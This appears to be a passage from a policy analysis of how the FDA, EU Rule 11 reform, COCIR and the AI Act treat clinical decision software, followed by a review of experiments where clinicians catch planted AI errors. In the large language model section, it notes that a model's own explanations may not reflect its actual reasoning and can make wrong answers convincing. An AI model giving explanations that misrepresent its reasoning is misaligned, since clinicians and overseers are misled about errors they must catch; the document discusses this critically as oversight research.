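National Law Review pointed out that at least one passage in the first version, dated 6 January 2026, still treated urgency as a reason for failing Criterion 3, possibly through an oversight. The FDA deleted the wording, reissued the guidance on 29 January, and called the change a minor correction. The examples are still somewhat ambiguous because the agency often writes that software fails "Criterion 3 or 4" and gives a specific output and urgency together as the reason. In September 2026, the FDA still listed the January guidance as the final version on its website.

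### Where the FDA draws the line

The FDA illustrates its policy on single recommendations with seven programs that would qualify, each matched with one or more similar programs that would not. Most of the programs that don't qualify are ruled out by the data they use. For instance, a program that proposes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment qualifies, but not if it also analyses brain scans. In two of the pairs, the programs differ only with respect to time.

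In the first, a program uses patients' history, duration of symptoms and documented findings to sort those with chronic low back pain into one care pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a surgical spine specialist. The FDA would not enforce device rules against this program, but it would if the program chose pathways for acute back pain after an injury, where the patient may need immediate treatment. Both uses could lead to surgery, so the invasiveness of the treatment doesn't explain the difference.

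In the other pair, on heart disease, the FDA would leave alone a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight. Officials confirmed in March that the 24-hour version fails Criterion 4, but added that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours does; the deciding factor is how soon the clinician must act.

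These lines are sensible for catching errors before a clinician acts. A doctor planning care for chronic back pain can examine the patient again, read the findings and ask a colleague. But while the FDA's test favors software that leaves time for review before the decision, it gives no weight to how long an error can stay hidden afterwards. A long-term heart score that is too low can go unnoticed for years, whereas a wrong 24-hour prediction is exposed the next day.

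A case can also be more urgent than the software's intended use. Someone with years of back pain can develop severe nerve compression that needs surgery within a day or two. If the software still recommends conservative management, the clinician has to make an urgent decision with a tool that the FDA treats as non-urgent.

In 2022, the migraine forecast would have failed Criterion 3 if shown to a neurologist, because it gives a risk probability for a specific condition. Under the 2026 policy, it might well benefit from enforcement discretion, provided that a single score is clinically appropriate, its inputs (including the weather) count as medical information, and the neurologist has time to consider the forecast.

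### Seeing the basis and noticing the error

Two of the FDA's examples illustrate Criterion 4. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for results in similar patients, and the other ranks depression treatments in much the same way. The chemotherapy program can be exempt because it supplies the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings on each drug's label. The depression program supplies none of these, so it is a device.

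Its manufacturer could fix this by adding the missing material. The ranking would stay the same, along with any mistakes in it. Whether doctors would then catch more of those mistakes depends on several things, which a simple formula separates:

P(error caught through review) = P(clinician looks at the basis) × P(the basis reveals the error, given that the clinician looks) × P(clinician recognises it, given that the basis reveals it)

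With illustrative values of 50%, 60% and 70%, review catches 21% of errors. Clinicians will catch some other errors without any explanation because the recommendation looks odd. Criterion 4 mainly affects the middle term. The advice to avoid information overload may help a little with the other two, but the FDA sets no minimum for any of the three.

Reviewing the basis for a recommendation can take a lot of work. If the chemotherapy program cites ten studies and a doctor needs 20 minutes for each, a full review takes more than three hours. An oncologist might do that for an unusual case. For most patients she will read just the summaries and miss any error that can be found only in the full reports.

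Whether clinicians can catch an error by reviewing the basis for a recommendation depends on the kind of error. They can spot a wrong body weight if the program displays its inputs, and a guideline applied to the wrong patient if it shows how it matched the two. But a statistical model can give too much importance to one factor across thousands of patients, and nothing in a single patient's explanation will look wrong. One FDA example is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. It is a device partly because clinicians can't see which variables influenced the recommendation or how the cases were distributed between the sites. From that information, a doctor could judge whether the program suits her patients in general, but not whether its recommendation for a particular patient is wrong.

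Disclosure is still useful, because a clinician who can't see the basis for a recommendation can only compare it with her own opinion. But meeting Criterion 4 is evidence only that clinicians have a chance to catch errors, and the FDA's guidance contains no estimate of how often they take it.

### Large language models

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are a harder case because they can produce the explanation as well as the recommendation. The guidance includes no examples of them. When asked about them in March, an FDA official said such software may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

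Some designs could let clinicians review recommendations reasonably well. If a model recommends an antibiotic and links to the relevant passage of a guideline, a doctor can check the recommendation against that passage. That may be easier than checking a conventional risk score with 40 weighted inputs. This check works less well when the model has misread the patient's notes or left out a second guideline that disagrees, because the linked passage is genuine and supports the recommendation.

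An explanation that the model writes in its own words is weaker evidence. It may not give the reasons that produced the answer, and it can read as fluently when the answer is wrong as when it is right. It may therefore leave the doctor more confident in a mistake than no explanation would. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists related problems that the FDA has raised: false output can look entirely credible, similar questions can get different answers, and manufacturers often build on another company's model without knowing much about its training data. Not knowing the training data makes it difficult for manufacturers to write the account of data and validation that the FDA recommends.

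The FDA raised those problems in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 on devices that use generative AI. The agency proposes to grade risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency also acknowledges that some users might not recognize incorrect outputs. It is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes software for patients any less directive.

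The paper did not change the January guidance. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and comments closed on 19 October, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper covers only software that is legally a device, so a language model that meets all four criteria is outside its scope. Whether a model meets Criterion 4 must therefore be decided before any of the paper's new ideas about risk can apply.

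### The argument over the looser policy

Critics of the 2022 guidance thought the FDA had gone beyond the law. According to BioWorld, regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson argued that Congress never mentioned time-critical decisions and that the extra conditions restricted both developers and doctors. The law firm Covington (2026) says others made similar complaints, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee.

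The critics have a good case on single recommendations. Criterion 3 refers to "recommendations" and doesn't require a choice of several. If only one antibiotic suits a patient, a program that must offer a list has to add drugs that the doctor shouldn't use, which is unlikely to make care safer. The 2022 rule also gave manufacturers a reason to withhold a clear answer. And regulation can harm patients by keeping a useful program off the market.

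Their case on urgency is weaker. Congress didn't mention urgency, but it did require that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and a doctor with two minutes to decide can't read much. The FDA kept urgency as a factor in 2026, even though it described the new guidance as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (quoted in Danzis and Dworkin, *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software*, 2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, which is fair for urgent software but understates how much they changed the treatment of risk scores.

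The best argument against the looser policy is the FDA's own from 2022, that people are more inclined to accept a single answer. If that is right, the agency has relaxed its rules for the format in which errors are hardest to catch. It gave no new evidence in the 2026 guidance that the concern was mistaken. The policy requires that only one option be clinically appropriate, but this condition offers less protection than it seems to, because the manufacturer makes that judgement first. If the software is wrong about it, the doctor won't see an alternative they needed to consider.

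Some clinicians don't want the responsibility that Criterion 4 implies. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument concerns regulated devices, but it is stronger for exempt software, which no regulator has checked before doctors see it.

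### Australia's exemption

Australia has exempted some clinical decision support software since February 2021. To qualify, the software must not directly process or analyse a medical image or a signal from another device. Its sole purpose must be to provide or support recommendations to health professionals, and the manufacturer must not intend it to replace their clinical judgement. These conditions resemble the American ones, but the Australian regulation does not separately require that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation. An opaque program could therefore qualify more easily in Australia than in the United States.

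Qualifying changes less in Australia, though, because exempt software is still a medical device. It doesn't need the entry in the national register that other devices need before sale, but it must meet the basic safety and performance requirements. The supplier must also notify the Therapeutic Goods Administration (the regulator) and report adverse events.

The regulator is now reviewing the exemption. Incident reports should give it more evidence than the FDA has on exempt software in the US, but they will undercount the errors that matter most here, because clinicians can't report wrong recommendations they never notice.

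## How does European law classify this software, and should human oversight lower the class?

Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation puts software in a class that needs outside review if it provides information "used to take decisions" about diagnosis or treatment, in the wording that the Johner Institute reproduces. The decision that triggers the rule is usually a clinician's, and no part of the rule lowers the class because the clinician checked the output first. In the United States, by contrast, software can fall outside the device rules if a doctor has the chance to review its recommendation.

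### Rule 11 as it stands

Decision software starts in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if the decision may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes also starts in class IIa, and moves up to class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I, but little software with a medical purpose falls into that class. Official guidance from 2019 gave one example, an app that calculates fertile days for people trying to conceive.

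Taken literally, the rule would put far more software in class III, since a bad enough mistake about almost any complaint may cause death. A wrong answer about a headache could leave a bleed in the brain untreated. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), where national regulators meet under the European Commission's chairmanship, avoids this result in its guidance, *MDCG 2019-11*, which it revised in June 2025 (Rev. 1). The group converts IMDRF's 2014 table into EU classes:

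| What the output does | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | IIa | IIa | IIa |
| Drives management | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Treats or diagnoses | IIa | IIb | III |

All nine combinations need a notified body, and six are in class IIa. Moving from a serious to a non-serious situation lowers the European class only for software that treats or diagnoses, whereas in IMDRF's own table it also lowers the category for software that drives management.

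In the MDCG's 2019 examples, a clinician's involvement does little to lower the class. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is in class IIa, whereas the FDA exempts a similar program altogether if it discloses enough. Software that diagnoses acute stroke from brain images is in class III, although a doctor would normally look at the images before treating the patient.

There is a case for ignoring the clinician's check when setting the class. The class determines whether anyone outside the company examines the software before sale. If regulators count on doctors to check the recommendations and doctors don't, nobody outside the company will have checked the software at all. But the rule groups different kinds of software together. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), even most apps that help patients manage their own condition have ended up in class IIa, the same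 class as the chemotherapy ranking.

COCIR, the trade association for European makers of imaging, radiotherapy and health IT products, argues in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) that Rule 11 has almost eliminated class I software and made the EU less attractive to developers. Software in every class has to meet the same general safety and performance requirements, but for higher classes a notified body samples more of the technical files and the manufacturer reports to the authorities more often.

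### The Commission's new wording

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 as part of a wider revision of the device laws. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists software among the products that would get lower classes. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the aim was to match the class to clinical risk and keep software from drifting into higher classes. The Commission expects the whole package to save more than €3 billion a year. It did no impact assessment, on the grounds that the measures were targeted and had no viable alternatives.

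Under the new wording, which COCIR quotes in full, software used for diagnosis, treatment, monitoring and similar purposes would start in class I. Its class would rise in these cases:

- to class III for critical situations where the patient could die or deteriorate irreversibly;
- to class IIb for serious situations where the patient's health could seriously deteriorate or surgery could result, and for driving management in a critical situation;
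- to class IIa for non-serious situations, for driving management in a serious situation, and for informing management in a serious or critical one.

This puts the MDCG's table into law almost unchanged. On the most natural reading, seven of the nine combinations keep their current class. The dispute concerns the other two, where software drives or informs management in a non-serious situation.

COCIR takes the phrase "in a non-serious situation" to cover every output for a mild condition. On this reading, all software for a disease falls into one of three situations, each leading to class IIa or higher, so no software can stay in class I. When several parts of a rule apply, the highest class applies, so another clause cannot lower it. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* takes the same strict view and concludes that the amendment mostly confirms what manufacturers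 already assumed.

Other lawyers read the proposal more leniently. Simmons & Simmons, in *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, says software would be in class I unless it informs or drives management in a serious or critical situation. A&O Shearman thinks significantly more software could fall into class I. Gleiss Lutz calls the new starting point a fundamental change, but warns that the wording about non-serious situations could put software back in class IIa.

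The structure of the text favours the generous reading, but its wording favours COCIR's. The Commission deals with driving and informing separately for serious and critical situations, which suggests that where it mentions only a situation, it means software that treats or diagnoses. On that reading, software that drives or informs care for a mild condition is not on the list and stays in class I. A starting class that no product can keep would also be strange. But a manufacturer that relied on the structure would be selling without a certificate and hoping that every national regulator agreed.

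COCIR also complains that the difference between "drive" and "inform" would determine whether software stays in class I. COCIR is right that the terms are vague. In the 2014 definitions, software that informs sets out options and aggregates information, but IMDRF doesn't make clear whether it has to do both. Many programs give a single conclusion, so on a narrow reading of "inform" they would all count as driving. A manufacturer can also just write "informs" in the intended purpose.

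But the difference between driving and informing doesn't seem to decide which software is in class I. No software is in class I on COCIR's strict reading, while on the generous reading driving and informing are both in class I for non-serious situations and class IIa for serious ones. It matters only in critical situations, where driving is in class IIb and informing is in class IIa.

On the generous reading, the line between non-serious and serious would determine whether anyone outside the company reviews the software. If regulators take the meaning of "non-serious" from IMDRF's 2014 document, they will also adopt its assumption that users can detect errors because the treatment is noninvasive. That assumption has little effect in Europe under today's guidance, since software for mild conditions needs review by a notified body anyway, but under the new rule it would help determine which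 programs skip outside review.

The Commission also wants to reduce the checks on class IIa devices. Notified bodies would assess the technical files of just one representative device per category, and would look at more files later only if safety data raised concerns. They could replace site visits with remote audits, and audit every two years where there are no safety issues. A company with ten similar class IIa programs might have only one examined in detail. So even if COCIR is right about the wording, decision software would probably get less outside checking than it does now.

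### Where the reform stands

Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* describes the draft report that Parliament's lead negotiator published on 1 July 2026, with more than 130 amendments. One amendment would let the manufacturer, its notified body or the Commission ask an expert panel for an opinion if a national regulator questioned the class of a product already on sale. Under the Commission's proposal, only the regulator could ask. An ambiguous Rule 11 would lead to many such requests.

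Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* (caleaeuropeana.ro), which draws on the committee's announcement, covers test environments for new devices, fees for small firms and overlaps with the AI Act, but not Rule 11. The full Parliament should vote between 14 and 17 December. Negotiations with the Council, which represents the national governments, can then begin. The Commission expected Parliament and the Council to adopt the law in the second quarter of 2027, so the current Rule 11 still applies and the wording of its replacement can still change.

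TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on the day of the committee's vote that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from those checks as notified bodies, just as COCIR's members would save money without them.

### COCIR's alternative

In April 2026 COCIR proposed a rule that would drop the distinction between driving and informing, and make the class depend partly on whether a health care professional oversees the output.

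| Professional oversight | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | I | IIb | III |
| Yes | I | IIa | IIa |

Software that helps doctors detect strokes on MRI scans would be in class IIa. An app that patients use alone to detect a stroke from smartphone images would be in class III, or IIa if a professional oversees it. COCIR puts software that predicts migraine risk in class I whether or not a professional is involved. It reasons that the remaining risk in non-serious situations is generally low, a more straightforward argument than IMDRF's claim that users will notice the mistakes.

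COCIR would prefer to have no class III for this software, and offers a second version in which critical software without oversight is in class IIb. It found only three class III software items in the EU's device database, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators. That could mean very dangerous decision software is rare, or that class III deters companies from making it.

It also objects that class III generally requires a clinical investigation, and argues that retrospective evidence may be scientifically stronger for diagnostic software. This is a fair point about accuracy, since running a program on 5,000 old scans with known diagnoses is a cheap way to measure how often it is wrong. But testing whether doctors who see the program's answer would notice its errors takes a study with doctors. If oversight lowered the program's class, the company would avoid the clinical investigation,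 which is the requirement most likely to lead to such a study.

COCIR's table ranks critical software with oversight (IIa) below serious software without it (IIb). Whether that ranking is right depends on how many errors professionals catch, and COCIR gives no figure for this. Suppose both programs are wrong equally often, patients on their own catch no errors, and an uncaught error does five times as much harm in a critical situation as in a serious one. The ranking is then right only if professionals catch more than 80% of the errors, or more than 90% if the harm is ten times as great.

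### Can anyone audit oversight?

COCIR argues mainly that software usually harms people indirectly, through what someone does next, so it matters who that person is. It also considers oversight much easier to observe than the difference between "informs" and "drives". An auditor can check whether a qualified professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it, whether that professional can reject, override or add to it, and who monitors the software's performance over time. COCIR also sets the condition that oversight must be "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective".

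Much of this is easy to check, such as whether a program waits for the doctor's approval. It is harder to tell whether the doctor's review would catch an error. Suppose the log shows that a doctor accepted all 400 doses the program calculated in a month. The doses may all have been right, or she may have stopped reading them. To find out, someone would have to recheck a sample of the doses or insert some wrong ones, and COCIR's text requires neither.

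It is also unclear who would check the oversight, since it happens in a hospital and a notified body audits the manufacturer. COCIR's wording refers to output "intended to be used with healthcare professional oversight", so the class would again depend on what the manufacturer writes in the intended purpose, the same problem COCIR complains of with the word "informs".

COCIR also defines oversight broadly. It counts both a professional who approves each output (in the loop) and one who only supervises the software's use, for example with a dashboard that shows whether its performance is drifting (on the loop). Its list includes insulin calculators for patients, which would be in class IIb, or IIa with oversight. No doctor is going to approve a dose before every meal, so in practice the oversight would have to be on the loop. If the calculator suggests 12 units instead of 4, only the patient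 can catch the error before the injection. The dashboard might help the clinic fix the program afterwards.

In urgent cases, professionals may not have time to check the software's output. COCIR puts software that predicts sepsis for health care professionals in class IIa because they oversee it, but the FDA refuses to exempt sepsis warnings because of the time pressure. COCIR requires that the professional be able to review the output "in a timely and clinically meaningful way". If the FDA is right about the time available, some of COCIR's own examples may not meet that condition.

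COCIR says its concept comes partly from IMDRF's 2025 document, but in that document IMDRF advises manufacturers to categorise software before applying any risk controls. COCIR repeatedly calls oversight a risk control. If it is one, oversight shouldn't affect the category under IMDRF's advice.

### Green's objection

A more basic objection is that oversight rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that help officials decide about bail or benefits. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise faulty tools. An agency can defend its use of a tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person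 when something goes wrong.

Under COCIR's rule, a company whose software is too unreliable for class III could add an approval button, declare that doctors oversee the output, and apply for class IIa. The software would make as many mistakes as before, but fewer people would examine it before sale, and the doctor who pressed the button would look responsible for the result.

There are decent arguments for lowering the class. Software in class IIa would still need review by a notified body and have to meet the safety requirements. Clinicians are also better placed than many of the officials Green had in mind. A doctor can examine the patient, order another test and see how the treatment turns out, whereas a judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Some credit for oversight also seems reasonable. If a radiologist reads every scan before seeing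 the software's answer, the combination is surely safer than the same software on a patient's phone.

Green would accept human oversight if an agency first justified using the algorithm and produced evidence that people can oversee it, and the public then reviewed and approved the plan. COCIR's rule could include a similar condition, under which a manufacturer would get the lower class only after showing, in a test that includes wrong outputs, that typical users catch enough of them. Manufacturers already have to show that a human check is effective if they want a lower software safety class under IEC 62304. Requiring the test would make COCIR's proposal considerably better than a presumption based on the disease. Green's objection holds if the test isn't required, because a professional's presence would then lower the class regardless of how many errors she catches.

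### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not lower their risk class because of it. Under Article 14, a company must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

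Article 14 also names automation bias. The company must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. Awareness is a low standard, because a doctor who knows about automation bias can still accept the wrong dose at the end of a long shift. Another article requires hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

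These duties depend on the device class. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if a notified body must review the device, which for decision software means class IIa or above. A program that moved to class I under a new Rule 11 would therefore no longer be subject to outside review or the Article 14 duties.

Article 14 also creates a difficulty for COCIR. If every high-risk system must already allow effective oversight, almost any AI product for hospitals could qualify for COCIR's lower class just by obeying the law. The criterion would separate products for professionals from products for patients, but would do little to separate well-supervised hospital software from the badly supervised kind.

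The Commission's reform would move the device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, would then not apply directly to devices. The Commission could write AI rules for devices itself, but would have to take the high-risk requirements into account. Its stated reason for the move is that the two sets of rules overlap and could stifle innovation. Medical Device Network calls the change a fundamental shift.

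CPME, which represents Europe's national medical associations, opposes the Commission's proposed revision. In its *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026), it objects that safeguards such as human oversight, staff training and checks for declining performance would no longer apply. It also points out that the AI Act already contains simplifications for medical devices. Parliament's health committee took a middle position on 3 December, according to caleaeuropeana.ro. It supports removing duplicate requirements, but wants the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices and health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

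### One back pain tool under five schemes

A useful test case is the FDA's example of a program that suggests one care pathway for chronic low back pain, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. We assume that a clinician reviews every suggestion before acting on it.

Most of the disagreement comes from the referral. Exercise and painkillers fit IMDRF's description of treatment in a non-serious situation, but spinal surgery doesn't. The tool never recommends an operation, and the surgeon will examine the patient before deciding whether to operate. Still, a patient the tool wrongly refers is more likely to have an unnecessary operation than one who never sees a surgeon.

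Under the current Rule 11, software goes into class IIb if the decision it supports may cause "a surgical intervention". This could mean any operation that follows from the decision, which would cover the referral, or only an operation that counts as harm, since everything else on the list is a bad outcome. On the second reading, only an unnecessary operation would count. The opposite mistake could be worse, because keeping a patient with severe nerve compression on exercises may do permanent damage, which on a literal reading points to class III. The MDCG's table gives class IIa whether the situation is serious or not, as long as the tool only drives management.

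| Scheme | Most likely result | Where it is arguable |
|---|---|---|
| IMDRF framework (2014) | Category I: drives management in a non-serious situation | Category II if possible surgery makes the situation serious |
| US policy (2026) | Legally a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules | Depends on only one pathway being clinically appropriate; the FDA would enforce the rules for acute pain after an injury |
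| Current Rule 11 | Class IIa | Class IIb if a referral may "cause" surgery; class III on a literal reading if a missed case may cause permanent damage |
| Commission's text (2025) | Class I on the generous reading, IIa on COCIR's strict reading | Class IIa if the situation is serious, or IIb if the risk of surgery also counts |
| COCIR's text (2026) | Class I, with or without oversight | Class IIa if the situation is serious, because a clinician oversees the output |

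## How often do clinicians catch wrong recommendations in experiments?

Reviewing every suggestion from the back pain tool protects patients only if the clinician rejects the wrong ones. Researchers usually test this by planting errors in a program's advice and counting how many of them clinicians follow. The results vary a lot. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated only about one in five mammograms correctly when the software's rating was wrong. In another, ear specialists and trainees rejected at least two-thirds of the wrong diagnoses that differed from their own.

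### Detection and false rejection

The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that users reject, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones. A study that reports only one of these can be badly misleading. Suppose the back pain tool makes 100 suggestions, 10 of them wrong, to four clinicians:

| Clinician | Wrong suggestions rejected | Correct suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
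| Rejects everything | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Rejects 30% without reading them | 3 of 10 | 27 of 90 |
| Reads and judges each one | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 |

The clinician who rejects everything catches every error but gains nothing from the software, because she makes all 100 decisions just as she would have without it. The one who rejects 30% unread would look moderately careful in a study that reported only detection. Only the clinician who reads the suggestions can tell good ones from bad. She rejects 60% of the wrong suggestions and 10% of the correct ones, and the gap between those rates, which is zero for the other three clinicians, is a rough measure of how well she tells them apart.

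Researchers often call these two mistakes over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how studies measure them, uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

A score that combines correct acceptances and correct overrides can rise even when users catch fewer errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. When the researchers added explanations and a breakdown of the advice, the share of cases in which participants correctly followed or overrode it rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. But the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Participants accepted more of both the correct and the wrong advice, and the score rose because correct advice was three times as common. With the same acceptance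 rates in each condition but an AI that was wrong half the time, the score would have risen only from 55.8% to 56.4%.

A doctor who follows wrong advice may have reached the same wrong diagnosis without it. To separate these cases from ones where the advice misled the doctor, some researchers ask for a decision before they show the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method to distinguish users who keep a correct decision from users who abandon it because of wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptance only where the user's first decision differed from the AI's. This measures influence more cleanly, but it leaves out every case where the user and the software make the same mistake. Those cases matter a lot for a safety argument because no disagreement prompts the user to look again.

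Many medical studies don't count how often clinicians reject wrong advice. They report only how accurate clinicians were after seeing it, so the meaning of the result depends on the comparison group. A comparison with unaided clinicians measures how much the wrong advice lowered accuracy, while a comparison with clinicians given correct advice also includes how much correct advice raised it.

### Physicians trained to use AI

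In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

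Participants did not have to look at the recommendations, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the main score gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

The preprint gives these results:

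| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The second row includes half marks for reasonable alternatives, so it isn't quite the share of correct diagnoses. Another registry entry for the trial, copied on MedPath, describes this scoring.

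The averages also understate the effect, because only three of the six cases given to the planted-error group contained errors. If all six cases were equally hard, and that group did as well as the other one on the three cases without errors, it would have scored only about 62% on the three with errors. The physicians who never opened the recommendations can't have been misled by them, so the effect on those who did open them was probably even larger.

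But the trial can't show how much worse the physicians given planted errors did than they would have done alone, because the comparison group had error-free advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 78%, the planted errors lowered scores by about 5 of the 12 points between the groups' raw scores, and error-free advice raised the comparison group's score by about 7. If they would have scored 70%, the group with planted errors still did better than it would have without AI.

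The effect of the training is also unknown because the trial had no untrained physicians to compare with, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis. Twenty hours of training didn't prevent the problem, but may have reduced it. ChatGPT-4o is an old model by now, but that matters less because the researchers chose the errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial that tested a nudge on 72 AI-trained physicians.

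### Earlier tests with images and alerts

An older and much larger experiment did measure unaided performance. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were as causes. Each participant was to judge two cases alone, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had systematically biased.

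The clinicians were 73.0% accurate without the software. The standard model raised this by 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2), and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5). The biased model's wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard model's advice raised it. On these figures, the software would improve accuracy on average if fewer than about one in five of its predictions were biased in this way.

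The researchers also gave about half the participants image-based explanations of the predictions. With the explanations, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points instead of 11.3. The 2.3-point improvement wasn't statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may have helped somewhat or not at all. This casts some doubt on the FDA's Criterion 4, which relies on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation. But an image-based explanation is only one kind of basis, and a list of guidelines or missing data might work better.

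Wrong ratings had a larger effect in a mammography experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
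|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

We can roughly estimate the rates of error detection and false rejection from this table. A radiologist who gave a wrong grade after a correct suggestion must have rejected the suggestion, so the false rejection rate was about 20% in every group. A radiologist who gave a correct grade after a wrong suggestion must also have rejected it, so very experienced radiologists detected at least 45.5% of the errors. They may have rejected other wrong suggestions but then chosen a different wrong grade. Experience helped with detection but hardly changed the false rejection rate.

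The radiologists didn't grade any mammograms unaided, so they may have made some of the errors anyway. In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms both with and without an AI's prompts. They made omission errors on the cancers that the AI missed, where their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested omission and commission errors together in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe medicines in nine hospital scenarios, each with one medicine that the patient shouldn't have. The software gave no alerts in three scenarios, correctly flagged the dangerous medicine in another three, and missed it and flagged a safe one instead in the remaining three.

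| Software | Students prescribed the dangerous medicine | Students left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students overrode about 36% of the false alerts and 8% of the correct ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But they followed nearly two-thirds of the false alerts, even though the researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them always to check the built-in drug reference, which they could open directly from each alert. Under the law's reasoning, these students had an excellent opportunity to review the recommendation, but most either didn't take it or didn't benefit from it. More complicated cases and interruptions made no significant difference.

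### Ordinary primary care

The experiments so far mostly concern hospital patients or cancer. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) comes closer to the everyday care that lower-class software is meant for. In this study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians read short descriptions of common adult complaints, each with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation to accept or reject. Every participant saw 21 cases, and the recommendation was wrong in 11.

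Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. The second figure counts as rejections 50 decisions that participants did not record in time. Without those, they accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of the correct ones.

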